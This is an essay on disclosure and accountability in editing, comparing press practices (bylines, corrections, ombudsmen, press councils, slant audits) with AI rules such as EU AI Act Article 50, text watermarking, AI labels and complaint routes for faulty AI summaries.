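Most American newspaper stories in the nineteenth century were unsigned. In 1863 General Joseph Hooker, annoyed by reports that gave away his army's movements, ordered the correspondents travelling with it to sign their dispatches so that he would know whom to blame. Bylines became routine only in the twentieth century, when editors also used them to reward good work. Bylines have never named the copy editor who cut the story and wrote the headline, and readers tend to blame the reporter for both.

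In the early 1900s, companies paid American newspapers to print promotional articles as news, and readers often did not know who owned the paper. The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 required newspapers and magazines that used the cheap second-class postal rate to publish the names of their editors, owners and main creditors twice a year, and to print the word "advertisement" on any article they were paid to run. Publishers argued that this violated the freedom of the press. In *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld the Act as a condition of the postal subsidy, so it did not have to decide whether Congress could impose the same rules on the press in general.

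The Post Office could easily notice a missing ownership statement, but an unlabelled advertisement was harder to catch because often only the publisher and the advertiser knew about the payment. Even with a label, readers may not realise that they are looking at an advertisement. In a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, 242 people looked at a news page with a labelled sponsored article, and fewer than 8% recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label used a plain word such as "advertising", as the 1912 Act required, instead of a euphemism.

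A credit line, such as "(AP)" at the start of a story, names who supplied it. In 1918 the Supreme Court heard a complaint that the International News Service was copying the Associated Press's stories and selling them as its own. The majority barred the copying while the news was fresh. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the real wrong was misleading people about who had gathered the news, and would have allowed the copying if the service explicitly credited AP.

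Newspapers mostly leave out credit lines when nobody enforces them. They gain little by telling readers that their rivals could have printed the same story. Lewis and colleagues found that at least 98% of British newspaper stories taken wholly or mainly from agencies or other media carried no agency credit.

In a quotation, an ellipsis marks a cut, and square brackets mark words that the speaker did not say. These are the only press customs that show readers where an editor has changed the text, and they apply only inside quotation marks. An ellipsis also doesn't show what was cut. If Bismarck had marked every cut in the Ems telegram, French readers would have known that he had removed something, but not that it was the king's explanation.

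### What Article 50 requires

The most detailed disclosure law for AI text is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Two of the duties in Article 50 affect editing.

A company that provides an AI system must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark, which readers normally cannot see. This duty does not cover standard editing, or output that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

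An organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must visibly label the text if it publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. It can omit the label if somebody holds editorial responsibility and the text has undergone human review or editorial control.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain where these lines fall. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules took effect, and left formal adoption until the translations were ready. By 5 November it had posted 23 language versions on its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. These are some of their examples:

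| Duty | Outside the duty | Covered by the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible mark | Grammar and spelling correction; minor polishing that leaves meaning and style alone; translation; transcription | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Visible label | A newspaper's AI summary that its editor-in-chief has checked; a chatbot's news summary that only the user sees; private correspondence | An unreviewed AI summary of an article about a town council; AI articles that an editor checked only for grammar |

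Somebody who knows the subject must review the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spellcheck, an automated review or a quick approval does not count. Many of Gieber's wire editors would not have met this standard, because they barely had time to read their copy. The organisation should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, much as the 1912 Act required newspapers to name their owners.

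If the organisation meets these conditions, readers learn nothing about its use of AI. A missing label can mean that a person wrote the article, or that AI wrote it and an editor checked it. The label is therefore closer to a warning that nobody responsible has checked the text than to a byline. This seems sensible for newspapers, because a responsible editor is more useful to readers than a notice about AI use.

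The rule fits AI summaries less well. It does not cover a chatbot's summary for a single user, even if a million people ask the same question and get much the same answer. The replacement headlines in Google Discover are more likely to count as published. The Commission says the exemption no longer applies when AI rewrites a text after an editor has signed it off, so a publisher's checks could not exempt a headline that Google's system wrote later. A headline about a town council would then seem to need a label, but "Steam Machine price revealed" probably would not, because the price of a games console is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

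Article 50 also contains little about payment, which older laws partly cover. EU consumer law already bans undisclosed paid placement in search results. It would be harder to catch a company that paid to have complaints about its product left out of a summary, because the omission would look like ordinary shortening.

### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that AI providers that sign promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a way to detect them. The code also encourages providers to give users a button that adds a visible label. Signatories that publish AI text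 promise to use clear labels or icons and to have a policy for human review, although media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Apple, whose phones summarise notifications, was not on the list. Apple must still obey the Act, but has to show that it complies in another way.

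### Whether a grammar edit that changes the meaning stays exempt

When Abdulhai and colleagues asked one model to fix only the grammar in a student's text, it reversed the student's premise. A provider might argue that such an edit is still exempt, because the system was correcting grammar and the Act exempts a system "to the extent" that it assists with standard editing.

The Commission's reading rules this out because it classifies edits by their effect. An edit stops being standard if it changes the text "in a material way" that affects its "meaning, style or intent". This is close to the Supreme Court's test in *Masson*, but broader because it includes style. A grammar edit that reverses a premise or a conclusion therefore needs a mark. An edit that turns a blunt complaint into an apologetic one probably needs a mark too, although the Commission also exempts "minor stylistic polishing"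 and leaves the boundary to case-by-case judgment.

In practice, the mark may be missing when it matters. A provider cannot mark only the grammar edits that went wrong, because it does not know which ones they are, and if it did, it would do better to correct them. The obvious alternative is to mark everything, as Anthropic has chosen to do.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of one Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes a word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", "grey" and "overcast" are both likely, and the model normally picks between them using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage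 match those the key would have produced, and the check is more reliable when the passage contains more such choices.

The watermark depends on how many words the model chose freely, while the legal exemption depends on whether the meaning changed. Anthropic says that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changed words for the watermark to register. If one of those corrections removed a "not", that would reverse the meaning, but the mark would probably be undetectable because a deletion adds no words that could carry it. A rewrite in a friendlier tone that preserved every claim would be much easier to detect.

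Translation shows the same mismatch in reverse. The Commission exempts translations from marking, but Claude marks them because it chooses every word. The exemption is also odd because a mistranslation can be harder to spot than a bad summary when neither the sender nor the recipient reads both languages. The Commission seems more cautious about articles on public matters, since its example of an AI-supported translation that needs no label is one that a person has reviewed.

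Marks can also make a person's own work look like a machine's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns public relations staff that a press release they wrote themselves could carry a watermark if Claude tidied it up. The watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but it can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited, so it is more like an agency's credit line than a byline. Another company's key would not detect Claude's watermark, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI's marking efforts were mainly for images and audio.

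Few readers can detect this mark in text. The Commission says that people who may be exposed to marked content should have the means to detect the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its text detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, news media and researchers. Anyone can check a file, such as an image, with a free tool.

Almost none of these rules would cover the message about Lee and the missing money. Changing "questioned" to "suspect" altered the meaning, so the edit was not exempt from marking. But the message was only seven words long. The code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, for watermarking text because marking shorter passages could spoil the writing, according to a Euractiv report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The tenant did not have to label the message, because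 the labelling rule does not cover personal use of AI or private correspondence.

A summary such as the notification "Lee stole money" normally needs a mark. But the Commission excludes very short outputs, such as single words and captions, and a company could argue that three words on a lock screen should be excluded too. Since early 2025, Apple has at least set its notification summaries in italics. The italics show the neighbour that software wrote the words, but not that the original message never mentioned stealing.

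### What AI labels do to trust

Labels affect readers, though not always usefully. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested them on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in a study published in 2024. People found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

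People were sceptical of the labelled headlines because they assumed AI had written them entirely, with no human supervision. That assumption would be badly wrong for an article whose author only asked for help with commas. A single label for all AI involvement would therefore mislead readers about most edited text, which is a good reason to exempt light editing from labelling.

People who admit to using AI also lose some trust, as Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments published in 2025, involving people such as job applicants and teachers. People lost even more trust when somebody else exposed them. A writer who doesn't expect to be found out therefore has a reason to keep quiet, as newspapers did about their agency copy, and a rule that relies on voluntary admissions will mostly reveal AI use by honest people.

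Readers may trust a labelled text less and still believe what it argues. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some people that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved people's support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect.

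Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people found the unmarked false ones more believable. If only some AI-edited messages are labelled, readers who get used to the labels may likewise assume that an unlabelled message is exactly what its sender wrote.

### When warnings work

A warning goes further than a label by telling people what might be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings by asking participants to diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested an answer for each of the first 60 pictures. It was right about 50 of them but always wrong about one mixture, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then diagnosed another 25 pictures without the AI's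 help.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misdiagnosed 13% of the tricky pictures. The rate was 20% among those who had read the same information as "80% were correct", and 29% among those who had read neither. Only the difference between the 13% and 29% groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted pictures.

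In the next experiment, some of the 198 participants received a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They got about 17% of the tricky pictures wrong while the AI was helping, compared with about 30% for the others. After the AI was switched off, the rates were about 14% and 28%, so the warning also halved the errors people carried over into their own work. The warning did not make them noticeably worse at the pictures the AI had diagnosed correctly.

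A third experiment added people who worked without any AI suggestions. The warning again gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more mistakes than those who never saw its advice.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how warnings of political bias affect ChatGPT's ability to change people's opinions. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a leading politician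 from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when participants saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest one. The milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%. A vaguer notice about biases that AI companies try to correct reduced it significantly less than either warning. Warned participants wrote more, argued back more, and afterwards trusted AI chatbots a little less in general.

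Even the strongest warning left most of ChatGPT's influence in place. The influence it removed was the correction of mistaken beliefs, so people ended up further from the economists' view than they would have been without the warning. In the tissue experiments, participants could look at the cells and reject only the bad advice. People arguing about trade deficits had nothing similar to check, and the warning made them resist an argument because of who seemed to be behind it. A government or party that wanted people to ignore accurate AI answers could use the same kind of warning.

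Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings about biased autocomplete and found no measurable difference, but their experiment could have missed a small benefit. For example, a 28% cut in a shift of almost half a point would be only about an eighth of a point. Warnings may also work less well against autocomplete because its suggestions, unlike the tissue pictures, have no visible right answer, and the writer can't argue with them as people argued with ChatGPT.

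A warning seems most useful when it names a specific fault that the reader can check. "AI can make mistakes" names no specific fault, so it gives someone reading a summary on a phone nothing to check. They could check "This summary contains an accusation that is not in the message," but the software would have to detect the problem before it could show that warning.

### Showing the changes to the author

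Tracked changes in a word processor show which words were added or deleted, information that AI labels leave out. They also go to the author, who is best able to judge the edits because he or she knows what the message should say. A recipient could do little with a notice that AI had helped to write the message.

Tracked changes that only the author sees also avoid some of the drawbacks of labels. A writer who had used AI only to fix commas would not lose the recipient's trust. The recipient would not see the draft either, which matters to anyone who asked an assistant to take the anger out of an email. Article 50 does not require tracked changes. Legislators could give providers a reason to offer them by limiting the standard editing exemption to assistants that show the author every change.

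The main weakness is that people often check AI suggestions hastily, and the way changes are displayed can make this better or worse. If an assistant has reordered a page, nearly every line is marked and the marks are useless. Listing changes to names, numbers, negatives and expressions of doubt separately from punctuation would help, so that a missing "not" isn't buried among 30 new commas. An automatic list would miss some changes of meaning, so authors would still need the full comparison. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a list helps people catch more errors than ordinary tracked changes do. Planting mistakes, as Tao and colleagues did, would be a straightforward test.

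Tracked changes cannot help with autocomplete, which leaves no earlier draft. When the recipient's phone summarizes a message, the author is not there to check the summary. The phone could instead show the sentence each claim came from, or underline words that have no basis in the message. Underlining "stole" would alert the neighbour, as long as the phone did not also underline every harmless synonym.

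## Codes, corrections and complaints bodies

Labels and tracked changes help only if somebody reads them and notices a problem. The press also tried to police itself by writing codes of conduct, printing corrections, appointing staff to hear complaints and setting up councils to rule on them. Publishers often did this to avoid regulation by law, which gave them a reason to keep the new bodies weak.

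### Codes of conduct

The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted its Canons of Journalism in 1923. The Canons required newspapers to correct serious mistakes promptly and to print only headlines that were "fully warranted by the contents" of their articles. The editors admitted in the text that they had no authority to enforce these rules.

They soon had a test case. The *Denver Post* had attacked the oilman Harry Sinclair's lease of government land, part of the Teapot Dome scandal, but stopped after Sinclair agreed to pay its owners. One of those owners, Frederick Bonfils, belonged to the society. Its members argued for years about whether to expel him but never did.

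Britain's Editors' Code, written by a committee made up mostly of editors, has more force. Since 2016 it has listed "headlines not supported by the text" among the inaccuracies that newspapers must take care to avoid. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) applies the code and handles complaints about most large British newspapers. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* reports that IPSO ruled against the news site Birmingham Live over two "actively misleading" headlines, one of which claimed Labour was scrapping pensioners' free bus passes.

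IPSO also received 123 complaints about a *Mail on Sunday* front page that said the duo Bob Vylan led chants of "death to Israelis" at Glastonbury. The chant was against the Israeli military, but IPSO did not find the headline inaccurate or misleading. Even with a clear rule about headlines, somebody has to decide how far a headline can stray from the facts.

### The Hutchins Commission and newspaper ombudsmen

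During the Second World War, Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, paid for a commission on the freedom of the press under Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago. Its report, *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947), argued that the few people who now owned the press had a duty to serve everyone else. The commissioners wanted newspapers to report events "in a context which gives them meaning", because accurate facts can still mislead. They proposed an agency, independent of government and the press, to assess the press's performance every year. Publishers disliked the report, partly because no working journalist had sat on the commission, and nobody created the agency.

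Some newspapers later hired their own critics. In 1967 the *Louisville Courier-Journal* and its sister paper appointed the first American newspaper ombudsman, John Herchenroeder, to handle readers' complaints. An ombudsman can see problems that outsiders can't. In 2009 Andy Alexander, the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman, discovered hundreds of unanswered correction requests, some five years old. According to Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, the paper then gave 30 editors and other staff "remedial training" and cleared much of the backlog.

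But an ombudsman depends on the employer's goodwill. The *Post* abolished the job in 2013, and the *New York Times* abolished its equivalent, the public editor, in 2017.

### How few errors newspapers corrected

Scott Maier, a journalism professor, measured how often American local newspaper stories contained errors and how often newspapers corrected them. For his 2005 study of errors, researchers sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to people named in them, and 3,287 replied. The study found errors in 61% of stories, but Porlezza and Russ-Mohl point out that this figure includes subjective errors, meaning statements that were accurate but misleading.

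*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), a later comparison, separates factual errors from subjective ones. The Americans found factual errors in 48% of the stories and subjective errors in 46.5%. They thought 15% of the stories had a wrong headline and 28% left out essential information. Most of the factual errors were fairly minor, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

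Maier then checked whether ten newspapers corrected their factual errors. Slate reports that about 69% of the people named in 3,600 stories replied, and they found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. None of the ten papers corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Editors can't correct mistakes they don't know about, and only about one in ten people who noticed an error had told the newspaper. Maier explains in Nieman Reports that many thought the error was too trivial to report, while others thought a correction would do little good or feared the newspaper would retaliate.

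Reporting an error hardly helped, though. Newspapers corrected four (3%) of the 130 stories whose sources said they had complained. With so few corrections, the difference from the overall rate could easily be due to chance.

The study assumed that the source was always right, so some of the complaints that failed may have been wrong. Others may never have reached an editor. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) relays Maier's suggestion that people may not have known how to report an error properly, and journalists may have ignored reports to avoid admitting mistakes in public. It is hard to believe that 126 of the 130 complaints were groundless when they concerned matters such as names and dates.

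Reporters also had little to gain from correcting themselves, because a reporter who corrects every mistake looks less reliable than a colleague who corrects none. Porlezza and colleagues compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person does better by not cooperating.

Organisations that look harder for mistakes publish more corrections. The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting people to report errors by phone and email. When the American broadcaster NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. A low number of corrections or complaints is therefore poor evidence that a newspaper or an AI company is accurate.

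### Press councils in three countries

A press council decides complaints in place of the newspaper. In 1973, private foundations in the United States set up the National News Council to examine complaints about wire agencies, broadcast networks and other national suppliers of news. The council could not fine news organisations or make them print its findings. The *New York Times* refused to cooperate from the start, and many other news organisations ignored it. Few readers heard about its rulings, so losing a case did almost no harm to a newspaper. The council closed in 1984 for lack of money and support.

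A royal commission recommended a press council in 1949, but British publishers set one up only in 1953, after an MP had introduced a bill to create one by law. By the late 1980s intrusive tabloid stories had discredited the council, and a government committee offered the press a last chance to regulate itself. In 1991 publishers replaced the council with the Press Complaints Commission, which could make a newspaper print a critical ruling but could not fine it. In 2009 the commission looked into phone hacking at the *News of the World* and said it had found no new evidence that anyone beyond one reporter and a private investigator was involved. Two years later it emerged that the hacking had been far more widespread. The newspaper closed, and the government appointed a judge, Brian Leveson, to lead an inquiry into the press.

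In 2012 Leveson recommended a new regulator, independent of editors and politicians, that could fine publishers up to £1 million. A separate body would check its independence. The main political parties agreed to create that body, the Press Recognition Panel, by royal charter. Most large publishers refused to seek the panel's approval and instead set up a regulator called IPSO in 2014. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the *Independent* stayed outside IPSO and handle complaints themselves. Parliament had passed a law that would have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay both sides' costs in many court cases, whoever won. No government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

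IPSO can order a newspaper to publish a correction and decide where it appears. It can also open an investigation into a publisher's standards and impose fines of up to £1 million. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) points out that IPSO has never done either, and that it cannot order an apology.

IPSO's record on individual complaints depends on how one counts. It received 6,534 complaints in 2025, investigated 555 and upheld 53, less than 1% of the total. IPSO prefers to say that 68% of its investigations ended well for the complainant. It appears to reach that figure by excluding 191 people who complained about an article that already had a lead complainant, and by counting the 193 complaints that ended in a settlement along with the 53 it upheld, which gives 246 out of 364.

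The panel prefers the lower figure, and it has an interest in the matter because it runs the approval system that IPSO rejected. Neither figure is a good measure of how well IPSO works. Hundreds of people may object to one article that breaks no rule, as may have happened when the *Spectator* drew 469 complaints about seven articles. A settlement can also satisfy the complainant without informing readers.

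A more serious criticism is that IPSO has not carried out any standards investigations. Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, blame the threshold, which they say requires breaches to be both serious and systemic. They are campaigning for tougher regulation, but IPSO's own cases show why patterns matter. The *Telegraph* miscalculated that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant, then repeated the claim in a comment piece, and the *Daily Mail* reused it. IPSO upheld a complaint against each of the three articles. Ruling on articles separately corrects the mistakes but does not examine why the claim spread so easily.

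Sweden's press council has operated since 1916. Publishers' and journalists' organisations created it and still support it. Senior judges chair it, and its members come from both the public and the industry. Since 1969 an ombudsman has screened complaints and tried to resolve simple ones quickly. A newspaper that loses must publish the ruling and pay a modest fee. Swedish law also requires every newspaper to name an editor who is legally responsible for its contents, so a complainant always knows whom to approach.

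| Body | Main funding | Participation | Strongest sanction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National News Council (US) | Foundations | Major newspapers refused | Publicity | 1973 to 1984 |
| Press Complaints Commission (UK) | Publishers | Most publishers, although the *Express* group left in 2011 | Published ruling | 1991 to 2014 |
| IPSO (UK) | Publishers | Most large publishers | £1 million fine, never used | Since 2014 |
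| Swedish press council | Industry organisations and fees | Most newspapers | Published ruling and a fee | Since 1916 |

The councils that lasted have steady funding from the industry and members who agree to publish rulings against themselves. Heavy penalties do not explain their survival, since Sweden's are light and IPSO has never used its heaviest. The National News Council relied less on publishers' money than the others did, but it could not survive without publishers' cooperation. The danger of industry funding is that publishers can keep a weak regulator going for years to avoid a stronger one.

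Ireland tried to make it worthwhile for newspapers to join its Press Council. When a newspaper defended a disputed story as fair and in the public interest, the Defamation Act of 2009 let courts consider whether the newspaper had followed the council's code. Members that followed the code therefore had a better chance in court, without the government deciding what they could print.

### What AI companies promise about editing

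AI companies have begun to publish codes for their models. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked to translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text should make only the requested change. In a chat, it may point out other changes that seem necessary. In the spec's example, a user asks the model to label computer code with data types, and the model should mention a likely bug in the code but leave it in place. Another rule forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by "selective emphasis or omission", which is close to what Entman called framing.

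*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's models similar guidance, which is close to what a good copy editor would do. A user who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one in a program, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

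OpenAI's rule is easier to test, because anyone can check whether anything else in the text has changed. Anthropic's approach is more helpful with vague requests. "Make this better" doesn't specify what the model should leave alone, so the model has to work out what the user would want.

OpenAI's rule is also a default that developers can override. A company that builds an email tool on OpenAI's models could instruct them to soften every complaint, and the person writing the email might never see that instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rule about editing.

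The rules that govern the summaries on people's phones are harder to find. In 2024 people testing an unreleased version of Apple's desktop software found the instructions for some of its AI features, including "Do not hallucinate." Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app deal mainly with harmful content.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's codes share a weakness with the Canons of 1923, because no outside body rules on breaches. When Claude Haiku reversed a student's premise during a grammar edit, it did what both codes advise against. Both companies present their rules as goals.

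Publishing the rules is still useful. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that the constitution helps outsiders evaluate Anthropic's approach critically. Customers can also compare an edit with the company's stated rule, which they can't do when the company keeps its instructions secret.

### How to complain about an AI summary

If a British newspaper misdescribes someone, they can write to the editor and then, in most cases, to IPSO. The route is less clear when an AI summary misdescribes them. Many AI products have a button for reporting a bad answer, but only the reader sees the button, and the reader may not know that the answer is wrong. The person described usually has to find the company's form for legal complaints or privacy requests.

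European data protection law gives those requests some legal force. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

The law does not guarantee that a correction is technically possible. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to a regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The equivalent for a newspaper would be to stop mentioning a person instead of correcting an error about them. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT produced a false claim that he had murdered two of his children.

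No AI company appears to publish how many complaints it receives about false summaries, how long it takes to answer them, or how many it accepts. Google took three weeks to ask the Munich publishers for more information. Apple suspended its news summaries about a month after the BBC's complaint, but few people can attract as much attention as the BBC. IPSO was slow, taking an average of 81 days over complaints that might have involved a breach, but it publishes its rulings and the reasons for them.

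An independent complaints body for AI editing would therefore be an improvement, but it would miss most errors if it acted only on complaints. The people in Maier's studies had a copy of the story in front of them and knew it was wrong, yet only about a tenth had told the newspaper. Lee doesn't know the notification exists. The body would need the power to investigate without a complaint, and a rule about when it must do so, such as after a set number of similar reports. Without the rule, it could leave the power unused for years, as IPSO has.

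Meta's Oversight Board offers one model for funding such a body. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to a trust that pays for the board, and it promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts. The trust makes it harder for the company to punish the board by cutting its budget. But the board's members can read the posts they rule on, while a body for AI editing would often have to reconstruct what happened from a user's saved draft, or repeat the request many times to see whether the fault recurred.

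### Correcting an edit that only one person saw

When only one person has seen a faulty summary of a private message, a public correction would spread the accusation further.

Wire agencies have a better method. When an agency discovers a mistake, it sends the correction to the clients that received the story, and if the story is bad enough, it tells them not to use it. The agency needs a list of recipients but doesn't have to make a public announcement.

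Phones could do something similar without giving the company access to anyone's messages. If a company discovered that one version of its software often turned reports of police questioning into accusations, it could send a fix to every phone that had that version. Each phone would then summarise its stored messages again and compare the results with the old summaries. The neighbour might see a note that Monday's notification had wrongly called Lee a thief. The phone would have to keep its old summaries for a while, and it should alert people only to serious changes, since few would care about a mistake in a shopping list. If the neighbour had already told the whole building, the note would not undo the damage, but the neighbour could at least tell people that the accusation was wrong.

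Fixing the software without telling anyone would resemble what journalists call scrubbing, when a news site quietly deletes or alters a faulty story. AI answers are usually corrected this way. Google can fix an overview today, and a customer who read it yesterday will never find out that it was wrong. Google could show signed-in users a correction the next time they search for the same company, but it would have to keep a record of what it had told them, and some people would reasonably prefer that it didn't.

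If a writing assistant made the mistake, the author is the best person to correct it. The tenant could write to the neighbour, "Sorry, the police only questioned Lee." Some messaging apps also let people edit a message shortly after sending it, and WhatsApp marks it as edited. But the tenant has to notice the mistake first. An assistant that kept drafts on the tenant's device could check them again after an update and point out any changed claims.

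Companies can also publish corrections about the system itself without revealing anyone's messages. OpenAI's release notes already contain a few. In February 2026 the company explained that a January update had accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could spend thinking in one of its settings, and that it had restored the previous level. Newspapers often tell readers less. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* describes a study in which only 30% of published corrections specified when the error had happened, and very few explained how.

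A similar note about editing could say that, between two dates, an assistant tended to delete expressions of doubt when it shortened text. People who used it then on a contract or a reference for a former employee would know to check their copies.

To write such a note, the company would have to look for faults without waiting for complaints. Jonathan Stray suggested that newsrooms check a random sample of their stories, for example 60 of the 1,000 they publish in a month, which would give the error rate to within about 12 percentage points. An AI company could get a far more precise estimate, without reading any real messages, by running its assistant on several thousand invented ones and checking which claims had changed.

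## Measuring slant from outside

A company that tests its own assistant can find out how often the assistant's edits change a claim. Slant is harder to find because each edit may look reasonable by itself. Suppose an assistant adds "perhaps" to a tenant's complaint about a landlord. The edit might even improve the complaint. But if the assistant does this to 60% of tenants' complaints and only 40% of landlords', it favours landlords. No tenant could show this from one message, so a complaints body that rules on one text at a time would dismiss every case.

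Finding slant therefore takes an audit, which means comparing many texts. Researchers have audited the news this way for about a century and have mostly argued about what to compare it with.

### Ninety-one reports of a collapse

In one of the earliest audits, *A Test of the News* (1920), the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz examined more than 3,000 articles about Russia in over 1,000 issues of the *New York Times*, from March 1917 to March 1920. They chose the *Times* partly because it had a reputation for accuracy.

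People still disagreed bitterly about the Russian Revolution, so Lippmann and Merz measured the news against a few events that nobody disputed. The Russian offensive of July 1917 had failed. The Bolsheviks had taken power that November and made a separate peace with Germany in March 1918. The generals who fought them had lost, and the Bolsheviks were still in power in March 1920. Lippmann and Merz asked whether the news had prepared readers for any of these events.

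It mostly had not. The *Times* reported 91 times that the Bolshevik government had fallen or was about to. *The Withdrawal of Russia* (1920), the part of the study published by the New Republic, reports that the news also generally assumed the Soviets would refuse to make peace with Germany. Lippmann and Merz blamed "hope and fear in the minds of reporters and editors", who wanted to win the war and trusted officials who wanted the same. They did not accuse the paper of lying.

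One false report of a collapse is little evidence of slant, because a government fighting a civil war often looks doomed. Ninety-one are hard to explain as bad luck, even if many of them repeated the same sources. But this method works only when later events settle the question, so it can't test whether a newspaper should call a tax cut "tax relief".

### A slant index for 433 newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used politicians as the yardstick. They measured whether a newspaper's wording was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, in four steps:

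1. They counted the two- and three-word phrases that each party used in Congress in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.
2. They dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever use, such as procedural ones, and kept the 1,000 that best distinguished the parties.
3. For each phrase, they estimated how its use changed with the politics of a member's constituency, measured by George W. Bush's share of the vote in 2004. This gave each phrase a weight, *b*, which is positive if members from Republican areas used it more.
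4. They counted the same phrases in the 2005 news coverage of 433 daily papers, leaving out opinion pieces where they could, and Associated Press copy.

A paper's slant is then

slant = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) ÷ Σ *b*²

where *f* is the phrase's share of all the paper's uses of the 1,000 phrases, *a* is the starting level estimated for that phrase in the third step, and Σ means adding up over all the phrases. The result answers an odd but precise question: if this newspaper were a member of Congress, how Republican would its constituency be?

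The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant. Who owned the paper explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from zero. Papers with the same owner leaned different ways in different places. The relationship between readers' politics and slant held when Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to affect, to predict how people voted. This suggests that the relationship didn't arise because slanted papers shaped their readers' politics.

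The 20% figure may be low because the index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, whose politics they knew, about 63% of the variation was noise. If the index is equally noisy for newspapers, readers account for about half of the variation that isn't noise.

The index compares papers with one another, so it cannot show that any of them is neutral. It can also count a paper's subject matter as slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because it scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. The paper often used the phrase "African American", which in Congress was a sign of a liberal speaker.

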